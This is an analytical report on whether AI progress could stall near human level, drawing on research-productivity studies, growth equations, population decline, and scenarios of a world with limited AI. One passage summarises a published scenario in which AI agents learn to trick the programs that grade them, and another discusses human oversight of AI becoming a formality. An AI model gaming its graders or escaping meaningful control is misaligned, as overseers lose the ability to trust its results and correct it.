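Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human level, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together. Human intelligence is limited by a brain that cannot be copied or sped up, but a company with one human-level AI could run many copies, make them faster and share what each one learned. By a conservative estimate in their report, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $1 billion would cost a little under $1,000 after ten years. Even if no single system got cleverer,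 a human-level system too expensive to use widely would probably not stay that expensive for long.

The argument implies that a stall well below human level is easier to explain than a stall exactly at human level. A shortage of money, data or ideas could stop progress at any point, but machines below human level would be less able to help researchers overcome it. A stall exactly at human level would require such an obstacle to appear just as millions of machine researchers became available.

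Models learn from human work, and people grade much of what they do, so progress could still slow around human level if nobody can tell a better answer from a merely different one. Identical copies may also share blind spots, so a thousand of them might agree on a mistake that a varied group of people would catch. Genewein and colleagues accept that how well groups of copies perform is an open question.

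Jagged capabilities are a bigger problem for the argument against a stall at human level, because human level is not a single point. Systems could stall far above people in mathematics but below them in judgement, and average out near human level. Running a million copies of such a system would produce many proofs but add little judgement. The argument therefore applies to machines that can do everything a person can, but gives little reason to rule out a stall among mature tools.

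An early stall has become less plausible because AI systems already speed up well-defined research under human direction. Researchers could use these systems to try to end a plateau that began now, so it would last only if they faced an obstacle that faster coding and cheaper experiments did little to remove.

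## Fewer researchers and harder discoveries

If AI stopped improving, further progress would depend mostly on human researchers and the tools they already had. Each percentage point of growth seems to take more research than the last, and in time the world may have fewer people to do it. A stall in AI could then become a broader plateau in which most other technologies slow down too.

### Measuring research productivity

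A technology can improve at a steady rate even if each researcher achieves less, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether this had been happening. For each product or industry, they divided the yearly growth rate by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is research productivity, the growth per unit of research effort.

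Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity therefore halved about every ten years.

Crops and medicine show the same tendency with more noise. American maize and soybean yields rose at a fairly steady rate from the late 1960s, while research on better seeds grew more than twentyfold. The increase was about fivefold if research on pests and weeds is included. The number of new drugs approved per unit of research fell by about 3.5 percent a year after 1970. For cancer, the years of life saved per scientific publication hardly fell, but the years saved per clinical trial fell by more than 5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the American economy as a whole had risen 23-fold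 since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth.

### Disputes over the measure

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that this method divides one year's growth by the same year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years and gradually loses its value. If research effort grows steadily and always produces growth twenty years later, the method understates research productivity by the same factor every year, so the delay alone doesn't change the downward trend. Depreciation matters more. When pests evolve to attack a resistant wheat, breeders have to develop a new variety just to maintain yields, and the method counts their work as research without a result.

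*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that a substantial part of the decline occurred because research, as it expanded, took in people with less talent for it. If so, discoveries may be getting harder more slowly than the raw figures suggest, and this part of the decline would end once research stopped expanding.

Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* offers the more hopeful explanation that people have become worse at looking for ideas, which better institutions could fix. But research productivity has fallen in chip making, plant breeding and drug development, which companies and governments organise in very different ways, so bad institutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

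*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that firms obtained more patents per unit of research over time. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that link stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

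Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents or file them mainly to block rivals. But if most patents had stopped representing real ideas, their link with productivity should have weakened, and it did not. The dispute affects how much AI could help. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy is to add researchers, including artificial ones. If Fort and colleagues are right, a million extra researchers might increase inventions much more than growth, because something other than a lack of ideas is holding firms back.

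### The idea equation

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with the equation

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the stock of knowledge, measured by how productive it makes people, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how much harder discoveries become as knowledge grows.

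Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge,

g = θ L^λ / A^β.

As knowledge accumulates, the bottom of the fraction rises. For g to stay constant, the top has to rise equally fast, which requires

growth rate of L = βg / λ.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 study, infers from it that β is about 3 when λ is 1. Knowledge then grows by 1 percent a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, which means it doubles every 23 years. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows.

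In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an economist commenting on an early version of the study questioned why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. The question is fair for chips. Their β is only about 0.2, so each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, although the percentage gain was smaller. For the whole economy, with β at 3, the absolute gain shrinks too. Once knowledge has doubled, a researcher adds only a quarter as much as before.

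Rich countries have kept the research force growing partly through changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer education and a rising share of workers in research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a rough calculation from Jones's work that such temporary changes account for about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly American growth since the 1950s. Once years of education and the share of workers in research stop rising, the research force can grow only as fast as the population.

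### How fast the population could shrink

In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A falling world population therefore cannot explain a plateau that starts in 2040. But the populations of the countries that do most research will probably shrink earlier, and China's has been falling since 2022.

Birth rates give an idea of how fast the population could shrink. In countries with low child mortality, a population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) gives an American rate of 1.62 in 2023, down from about 3.6 in 1960. If the whole world settled at 1.8 and a generation lasted 30 years, each generation would be about 14 percent smaller than the one before, a fall of 0.5 percent a year. At 1.55, the population would fall by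 about 1 percent a year.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that such a decline is the most likely course for humanity and that nothing will stop it automatically. They observe that no country where women's average lifetime births fell below 1.9 has since returned to replacement. They also argue that a smaller population would not leave more for everyone. One person's discovery can benefit everyone else at no further cost, so a world with fewer people has fewer discoverers and makes less use of each discovery. They want the population to stabilise without anyone being forced to have children.

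If the population fell by 0.5 percent a year, ten billion people would become about 2.2 billion after three centuries. That would still be more people than lived in 1900, when technology was advancing quickly. The difficulty is therefore more than the number of people. In 1900, there were easier discoveries left to make, and the population was growing every year.

### A ceiling on knowledge

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) works out what the idea equation implies if the population, and with it the number of researchers, shrinks at a constant rate η.

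1. The research force at time t is L₀e^(−ηt), where L₀ is its present size.
2. Putting this into the idea equation and collecting the terms in A on one side gives A^(β−1) dA = θ L₀^λ e^(−ληt) dt.
3. Integrating from now until time t gives A^β = A₀^β + βθL₀^λ (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη), where A₀ is present knowledge.
4. The present growth rate g equals θL₀^λ / A₀^β, so the equation becomes A^β = A₀^β [1 + (βg / (λη)) (1 − e^(−ληt))].
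5. As t increases, the exponential term vanishes and knowledge approaches the ceiling

A* = A₀ (1 + βg / (λη))^(1/β).

With g at 1 percent, η at 0.5 percent, β at 3 and λ at 1, the ceiling is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times present knowledge. If income per person rises in proportion to knowledge, people would never become twice as rich as they are now. At 2 percent annual growth, income would rise 1.9-fold in about 33 years.

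The next table shows how the ceiling depends on β and on the speed of the decline, with g still at 1 percent and λ at 1.

| How much harder discoveries become | Population falls 0.5 percent a year | Population falls 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no harder) | 7.4 times | 2.7 times |
| β = 1 | 3 times | 2 times |
| β = 2 | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| β = 3 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

The top row shows that even if Fort and colleagues are right that ideas are not getting harder to find, a shrinking population still leads to a ceiling, because the number of new ideas each year falls towards zero. The ceiling is much higher, though. A rise of 7.4 times is about what the leading economies would gain in a century at their usual growth of 2 percent a year.

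Jones argues that a slow population decline would not keep incomes rising by leaving more buildings and machines for each person. Equipment wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations are unlikely to shrink faster than about 1 percent a year, so capital per person would not keep growing.

Jones's model assumes that knowledge is never lost. He mentions evidence Michael Kremer collected that the isolated people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, and written records make them less likely. But a shrinking industry could still lose practical skills that nobody has written down, and living standards could then fall below the ceiling.

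### Stalled AI and the ceiling

AI that has stopped improving could still make every researcher more productive. Multiplying each researcher's effort by 10 has the same effect in the equation as employing ten times as many people. With λ at 1, this multiplies g by 10 and raises the ceiling from 1.9 to about 3.9 times present knowledge. Multiplying effort by 100 raises the ceiling to about 8.4 times. Each further tenfold increase about doubles the ceiling, because discoveries keep getting harder.

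A fixed stock of AI researchers that worked without any humans would have no ceiling, since its numbers would not fall. With L constant, the idea equation gives

A = A₀ (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

so with β at 3, knowledge eventually grows in proportion to the cube root of time. Tadepalli uses the same equation for AI research and obtains the general rule behind this result, that A^β rises with the total research done so far. Eight times as much accumulated research yields about twice the knowledge.

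These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts. The table assumes that knowledge would grow by 1 percent a year at today's level of research effort, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

| Research effort | Knowledge after 100 years | After 300 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 0.5 percent a year with the population | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Same, with AI multiplying effort by 10 | 2.9 times | 3.6 times | 3.9 times |
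| Same, with AI multiplying effort by 100 | 6.2 times | 7.8 times | 8.4 times |
| Stays at today's level | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | None |
| A fixed stock of AI does 10 times today's research | 3.1 times | 4.5 times | None |
| Grows 3 percent a year | 2.7 times | 20 times | None |

For the first century, a shrinking research force makes only slightly less progress than a constant one. Most of the slowdown occurs because discoveries get harder while the research force no longer grows. Stabilising the population, as Spears and Geruso hope to do, would remove the ceiling on progress but would not restore steady growth.

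The gains from stalled AI would also come early. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 10, knowledge would at first grow by 10 percent a year, but growth would fall below 2.5 percent within ten years and below 1 percent within thirty. Multiplying effort by 100 would triple knowledge in the first decade, which would be a decisive transition if the economy could use the discoveries that fast. Clinical trials, construction and other bottlenecks would probably spread the gain over a longer period.

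A tenfold gain is a demanding assumption for tools that still need people, because the parts of research that stayed slow would limit it. Publication counts are a poor guide to the true gain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. Productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI. And if AI leads many scientists to the same well-documented questions, duplication increases and λ falls. But the evidence is mixed, since the same review reports that biologists did more work on neglected proteins after the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted their structures.

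AI that kept improving would change the result. To keep knowledge growing by 1 percent a year while the population fell by 0.5 percent, AI would have to raise each researcher's effective effort by 3.5 percent a year, doubling it every twenty years. That is slow compared with recent progress in AI. If AI could do research without people and the number of AI researchers grew by 30 percent a year, knowledge would eventually grow by 10 percent a year. Growth could speed up further if discoveries also made each AI researcher more efficient.

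### Hanson's pause and MacAskill's balancing act

The economist Robin Hanson forecasts that falling birth rates will cause a long pause in innovation. He thinks shrinking economies innovate much less than growing ones, because an invention costs about the same to develop however many people buy it, but earns less in a shrinking market. He expects innovation to almost stop as the population falls, and to recover only after groups that keep having many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have grown from small minorities into most of humanity, which would take centuries.

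Hanson accepts that human-level AI could prevent the pause if it arrives first, so his forecast depends on AI as much as on birth rates. The United Nations projects that the world's population will begin to fall in roughly sixty years. For the pause to begin as he describes, AI progress would have to stall soon and stay stalled for most of that time.

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses stagnation more generally in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that discoveries become harder every year and that modern societies make up for this by training more researchers. In his view, once the population stops growing and most talented people already have the chance to do research, societies can no longer compensate in this way, and progress slows. He sees AI that could take over research as one of the main ways to escape stagnation, which worries him mainly because staying at one level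 of technology for a long time would be dangerous.

MacAskill's account needs fewer assumptions than Hanson's. In it, growth slows as soon as the number of researchers stops increasing, even if birth rates recover to replacement and no economy shrinks. The slowdown would also be gradual, so the plateau would have no identifiable starting year.

### Untapped talent

The number of researchers can grow while the population shrinks if more people get the chance to do research. Jones has written of "finding new Einsteins" among people kept out of research by poverty in China and India or by barriers against women. He also cites a suggestion that movement to cities could delay the slowdown, because city dwellers produce a disproportionate share of new ideas.

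This reply is strong for the rest of the century. If the world's effective research force could expand tenfold, it could grow by 3 percent a year, enough to keep knowledge growing at 1 percent, for about 77 years. Ekerdt and Wu's finding about falling ability matters less here than it would in a rich country that already trains most of its talented people, because a gifted girl in rural India who never had a physics teacher is no weaker a candidate than the researchers already at work.

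The expansion would still end eventually. In the idea equation, a tenfold increase in people has the same effect as a tenfold gain from stalled AI, raising the ceiling from 1.9 to 3.9 times present knowledge. Untapped talent can delay a plateau for several generations, but it cannot remove the ceiling if the population keeps shrinking afterwards.

### A recovery in birth rates

Birth rates might recover on their own, because people who want large families leave more descendants. Jones accepts that this selection could favour groups with high fertility, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women averaged more than seven children in recent decades.

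Suppose such groups make up 1 percent of the world and grow by 2 percent a year, while everyone else declines by 0.7 percent. The total population would fall to about 53 percent of its starting level after 130 years and then rise again, and the growing groups would form a majority after about 170 years. This recovery would happen only if the children stayed in the group and kept having large families. Many groups that once had large families had fewer children as they became richer and better educated. The Amish usually leave school at about fourteen, so a world full of people like them might have a growing population and very few scientists. A recovery in births would help research only if some of these communities took up science and still had large families.

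Governments may also try to raise birth rates, though their record is poor. South Korea spent more than $200 billion trying, and its fertility rate still fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. In Jones's model, a society that adopts the best policy soon enough can return to a growing population and rising incomes, but if it waits too long, even an ideal planner would let the decline continue. By then the society has much knowledge and few people, so one more potential researcher adds too little to growth to justify the resources needed to raise a larger generation.

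AI could affect birth rates. In Wabenga Yango's model, better AI raises fertility modestly by making families richer, while longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. Better AI would instead lower fertility if it replaced workers so easily that wages fell, although Wabenga Yango considers such easy replacement implausible. Even if AI raised fertility by making families richer, it could offset some of that increase by improving medicine enough to lengthen lives.

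### AI in place of missing workers

Ageing countries already use machines to make up for a shortage of workers. Wabenga Yango cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that countries with the most old people relative to workers also have the most robots per worker. AI could therefore keep factories, offices and some care services running as the workforce shrinks.

That would protect output, but a robot that replaces a warehouse worker helps research only if it frees somebody to become a researcher. If AI let a society raise the share of its people in research from 1 to 5 percent, the ceiling would rise from 1.9 to about 3.1 times present knowledge. The gain would probably be smaller, because in this case the new researchers might be less able on average than the existing ones.

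If AI could do all of the researchers' work, replacing them with AI would solve the problem. The table assumes a fixed stock of AI researchers, but a society with such AI would have little reason to keep the number fixed. Even if the software never improved again, companies could build more computers and run more copies, and growth would continue until energy, materials or experiments ran short. A shrinking population can therefore cause a lasting plateau only if AI cannot do research without people, however useful it is to them.

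## What a stable world with limited AI would look like

Societies could use AI heavily for generations without ending a plateau, as long as AI still depended on human workers. In this non-transformative equilibrium, growth would stay within or below its historical range. The equilibrium would last only if three conditions held at the same time.

### What the equilibrium requires

For this world to remain stable, people must still do some essential work. If machines took over all of it, people would no longer be needed for production, even if growth stayed ordinary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts something close to this after 2030. People might keep jobs in dementia care or sport, but the economy could grow without their work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that growth will accelerate once human thinking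 is no longer essential, until a shortage of physical capital limits it.

A stable world also requires that AI not speed up AI research enough to make progress accelerate. If it did, the first condition would probably fail soon after, because far more research effort would go into the tasks machines still did badly. Slow construction might limit economic growth for a while, but a government with rapidly improving AI could gain power over others before growth statistics changed.

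Finally, schools, courts, police forces and tax systems have to adapt as quickly as AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. If they react too slowly, output could grow normally while fraud, cyberattacks and job losses accumulate. Voters might support a government that promised order through mass surveillance. Governments can influence this condition more than the others, since they can reform their own institutions or slow the use of AI in sensitive work.

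### Version one: the tools stop improving

In the first version, AI stops improving, but people go on learning to use it until nearly everyone who could benefit from it is using it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe the light bulb as a technology of this kind. It raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, and the effect faded once the market was saturated. Output per hour stayed higher, but it grew no faster than before.

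Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI will make American output 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The 2075 gain equals less than two years of ordinary growth. According to the Concord Coalition's *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, the economist Kent Smetters said these estimates apply to the type of AI in common use at the time. AI has improved since, so a plateau that began now would bring a larger gain, but even three times the 2075 figure would equal about five years of growth.

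Penn Wharton expects AI to add a lasting 0.04 percentage points a year to growth after 2055 by shifting activity towards sectors whose productivity grows quickly. This part of its model is questionable because the Baumol effect shifts spending towards sectors whose productivity grows slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists about a similar world. In its slow-progress scenario for 2030, as Wladawsky-Berger summarises it, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. On METR's tests, the best systems had already reached about that level of programming by spring 2026. The median economist expected growth of 2 percent a year by 2050 in this scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. InvestmentNews'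 *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 to 59.2 percent. An ageing population would probably account for much of that fall.

Most people would still have jobs. Translation, legal forms, tutoring and routine software would cost almost nothing, while a plumber's visit or a nursery place would cost more each decade.

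### One hospital from 2030 to 2080

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, AI stops improving in 2030, and a hospital spends the next decades learning to use the AI that already exists. Wages rise about 1.4 percent a year, doubling in fifty years, while hands-on care takes as many hours per patient as before. All prices are in constant dollars.

| Cost of an average admission | 2030 | 2055 | 2080 |
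|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and paperwork | $5,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Hands-on care | $12,000 | $17,000 | $24,000 |
| Drugs, buildings and equipment | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $21,000 | $27,500 |
| Care as a share of the total | 60 percent | 81 percent | 87 percent |

In 2030, AI drafts the reports on scans and a radiologist checks each one. By 2055, software reads most scans within minutes, and the hospital has turned its billing office into a ward. The hospital still employs radiologists, but they spend their days on procedures, disputed cases and talking to patients, which count as care in the table. At night, four nurses still look after 24 beds, and each earns about 41 percent more than in 2030. By 2080, a patient with a worrying cough can get a reliable diagnosis in a morning, but her elderly father waits six weeks for a place in rehabilitation because the hospital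 cannot recruit enough staff.

An admission costs 37.5 percent more in 2080 than in 2030, but incomes have doubled, so it takes a smaller share of a typical income. That saving would disappear if people were admitted 50 percent more often, perhaps because they lived longer or cheap tests found more disease. The result also depends on the first condition. If robots halved the hours of care per patient by 2080, care would still cost $12,000, and the whole admission would cost less than in 2030.

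The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when Hinton predicted their disappearance, according to the British magazine Prospect. Narayanan suggests in his World Bank slides that the other tasks radiologists do may not fully explain this, because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But radiology is only one profession, in a growing industry, so its success is weak evidence that others will survive.

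### Version two: AI improves but spreads slowly

In the second version, laboratories keep producing better AI systems, but each industry takes decades to absorb them, so prices fall in one field after another instead of all at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a moderate scenario in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories by 2030. Even so, the median economist expected growth of only 2.8 percent a year by 2050, with 57 percent of adults in the labour force. These figures are expert judgements, not model outputs.

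Faster growth of this kind would help governments pay for the adjustment. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a simulation in which American productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. If workers moved gradually into new jobs and employment stayed full, the federal deficit would be 3.7 percent of output in 2035 instead of 6.2 percent. The simulation assumes full employment, so it is not evidence that workers would find those jobs.

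In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of directing and controlling AI systems. Most people did manual work before the Industrial Revolution. Factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality, respond to breakdowns and do some tasks that machines still cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor expect office work to change as much.

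Control in their sense can involve auditing a system before using it, watching for unusual behaviour, limiting its access to data, and installing "circuit breakers" that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, which would waste most of the gain from automation and often lead the person to approve everything without looking. People would also have to specify what they wanted, which can take a surprising amount of the total effort, as it does when commissioning software.

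Truck driving shows how much work can remain in a job after one task is automated. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who lists drivers' other duties, including two safety inspections a day, keeping food at the right temperature, making repairs, dealing with customers and moving around crowded delivery yards. She expects these to be much harder to automate than driving on a highway.

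This account has two weaknesses as a forecast of employment. Factories kept some people to control the machines, but they needed far fewer workers to make each product, and most of the others eventually found work in services. If supervising an AI takes a tenth as long as doing the work did, everyone can stay in the occupation only if customers buy ten times as much. Many of the people who left would probably have to find work in care, teaching and repairs.

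Human control could also become a formality. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the risk of damaging errors to restrain them. That restraint is believable where the firm bears the consequences of its mistakes, but much less so where customers or the public do.

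### Version three: stagnation with a shrinking population

In the third version, AI stalls and the population falls by 0.5 percent a year. Suppose AI had already made each researcher ten times as productive and income per person rises in step with knowledge. By the earlier calculation, income per person would grow by an average of about 1.1 percent a year in the first century. Over the next two centuries, that average would fall to about 0.1 percent, and total output would shrink by about 0.4 percent a year.

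Employers would compete for workers, so a general shortage of jobs would be unlikely. AI would run offices and warehouses that could no longer find staff, and an increasing share of the remaining workers would care for old people. Houses in shrinking towns would become very cheap, but services with fixed costs would become more expensive for each resident. A town of 100,000 would have about 61,000 people after a century. If its water pipes cost as much to maintain as before, each resident would pay about 65 percent more. Governments would also have fewer taxpayers to repay old debts.

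The slowdown follows from the idea equation if discoveries become as hard to find as Jones estimates. The details of daily life are guesses, and a society with fewer people might abandon some towns and keep others full.

### A published plateau with two endings

The most detailed story about a plateau, "The Plateau", runs only to 2029. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote it as part of *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In the story, developers run out of good training data by 2026, and artificial data is a poor substitute. AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. A trade war and an economic downturn reduce investment, so companies turn to small, cheap models that run on phones. Early in 2027, the fictional company FrontierAI makes a last attempt to restart progress by training a model with five times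 the computing power of any public one.

In the first ending, "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants, research tools and digital companions. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and most people have time to adapt. Investors cautiously return in 2028, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

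In the second ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", FrontierAI's model works well, and four months later a rival releases a similar one for anyone to download. A research collective removes the downloadable model's safeguards in December 2027. Criminals use the altered model to attack retailers, delivery networks and local governments, and public trust in AI and online news collapses. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models, and small firms have to pay AI companies for protection.

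The second ending shows how the third condition could fail while people still did most of the work. Jones explains that weak links make this danger worse because, if production is a chain, an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system.

The story's dates are already wrong, because AI capabilities and investment both rose quickly through 2026. The same events could still follow a later stall, but the Centre for Future Generations did not derive them from a model. It says its team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up its own research at least threefold, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant, grouped the rest into stories and revised them with help from outside experts. It assigned no probabilities, and it drew its charts of computing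 power and automated research to fit the stories.

The team deliberately left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, a choice that particularly affects "Decentralised Mayhem". It thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it did not consider those futures unlikely. The two endings therefore can't be used to estimate how often open models would lead to disaster.

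### How workers and owners would share the income

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. According to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), the share in companies worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012, roughly half as fast. During a plateau, this decline could continue, stop or reverse.

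Whether more AI raises or lowers the labour share depends on how far the price of AI falls as the supply grows. Suppose the amount of AI in use doubles. If its price falls by 30 percent, total spending on AI rises by 40 percent. If the price halves, spending stays the same, and if it falls by 60 percent, spending drops by a fifth. The price falls furthest when AI cannot do the tasks that people do, because extra AI is then of little use without more human work. Wabenga Yango shows that, in his model, more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, raises it if the elasticity is below 1, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 1.

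Labour's long-run share of income depends on which tasks people keep. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour eventually receives almost all income if people permanently keep some tasks, nothing if they keep none, and about 64 percent if the human tasks dwindle without ever disappearing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* describes another case in which labour's share holds steady, however much computing power the economy adds. In that case, AI does all the mental work, people keep an essential physical task, and the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work is 1.

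In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), an illustrative simulation, labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people and about 60 percent if new tasks balance those lost. Narayanan and Kapoor's jobs directing and controlling AI would count as new tasks, so the number of these jobs affects how income is divided as well as who has work.

Pay can rise while labour's share of output falls. In Wabenga Yango's main example, 10 percent more AI raises wages by about 0.35 percent and output by 1.38 percent. Even if labour's share rises, a small group could collect most of the wages when the remaining human tasks need rare talent or a licence that few people can get.

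*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes scenarios in which human thinking stays essential. In these scenarios, inequality rises at first, because a few people own most of the AI, and later falls back towards its earlier level as AI's share of income shrinks. People whose whole careers fell within the first stage would benefit little from the later fall.

### Steady growth with ruined careers

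National figures can barely change while an occupation collapses, because most occupations are small. Suppose an occupation employs 300,000 people, and two thirds of them lose their jobs within five years. Even if none of them worked again, unemployment would rise by only about 0.13 percentage points in a workforce of 160 million. If each lost $30,000 a year, the total would be $6 billion, or about one five-thousandth of American output. The losses would still be severe for the workers' families and for any town where many of them lived.

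Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI helps most professionals without replacing them, but that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs. Narayanan's slides compare this with the internet, which had small effects on productivity and helped people in most jobs but devastated some professions over a few decades. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* goes further, arguing that even wide use of current AI would rule out business as usual.

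Slow change would protect some current workers but harm people trying to enter their occupations. If an occupation's workers are spread evenly over forty-year careers and employers stop recruiting, half of the workers will have retired after twenty years. Employers would not have to dismiss anyone, but young people who had spent years training for the occupation would find no vacancies.

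## Whether such a world could last for centuries

A world with limited AI could plausibly last for one working life, since the obstacles to better AI would only have to hold for about forty years. For it to last three centuries, those obstacles would have to hold while some ten generations of people looked for a way past them. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that people would eventually find one.

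### Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the possible futures into four families:

- Extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps falling and recovering without ever rising far above its present level.
- Plateau, in which technology levels off and the human condition stays much as it is.
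- Posthumanity, in which the human condition changes radically, for example because people live for more than 500 years on average or number more than a trillion.

His plateau is broader than a non-transformative equilibrium. If machines took over every job but people still lived for eighty years and thought much as they do now, the world would have gone through a decisive AI transition but would arguably still be on his plateau. But a cure for ageing developed without AI could end his plateau.

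Bostrom's argument applies to AI through a more general claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as research does not effectively stop. If human-level AI is possible, the conjecture implies that somebody will build it. Bostrom adds that people may not use a capability once they have it.

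Bostrom gives little weight to a plateau at today's level, because it would require humanity to have reached its final condition during the fastest change in recorded history. A somewhat higher plateau avoids that coincidence, but something would still have to stop technology from advancing further, and he considers three explanations.

A plateau could last for centuries if physical law forbade anything better. He rejects this explanation because known physics seems to allow posthuman forms of life. It is weaker still for human-level AI, since the brain already shows that matter can do everything a human worker does.

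If every step toward an advanced technology is feasible, Bostrom argues, a large number of steps would only delay it. The technology would be permanently out of reach only if it required systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. He mentions Charles Perrow's argument that safety mechanisms can give complex systems new ways to fail, but thinks that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. This kind of barrier is unlikely to stop AI, because developers already train models by trial and error on an enormous scale.

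People might also decide to stop research, though the result would be a deliberate prohibition rather than an ordinary plateau. Their unwillingness to continue would have to be strong enough to halt research in every country and underground group, and it would have to last for tens of thousands of years. They would also have to sustain it without tools such as mind control, which would themselves transform human life.

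Bostrom concedes that a plateau might have "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse, because every cycle of collapse and recovery gives civilisation another chance to break through or die out, whereas a plateau could be completely static. His example is a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve the status quo. In a shorter chapter with the same title, Bostrom argues that a world government might manage this when single countries could not, because it would have no competitors. In the past, if one country's policies stopped its growth, other countries kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform.

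This concession does little to show that the plateaus considered here could last, because they contain rival states and companies that would all gain from better AI. A world government that used AI to watch everyone would itself result from a decisive transition in the distribution of power.

### How far the premises hold

Bostrom's reply about feasible steps assumes that enough research will get done. Suppose the remaining steps towards human-level AI would take today's number of researchers 300 years. If that number shrank by 0.5 percent a year, all the research they ever did would add up to only 200 years' worth at today's level (1 divided by 0.005). They would never finish, even though every step was feasible and research never quite stopped.

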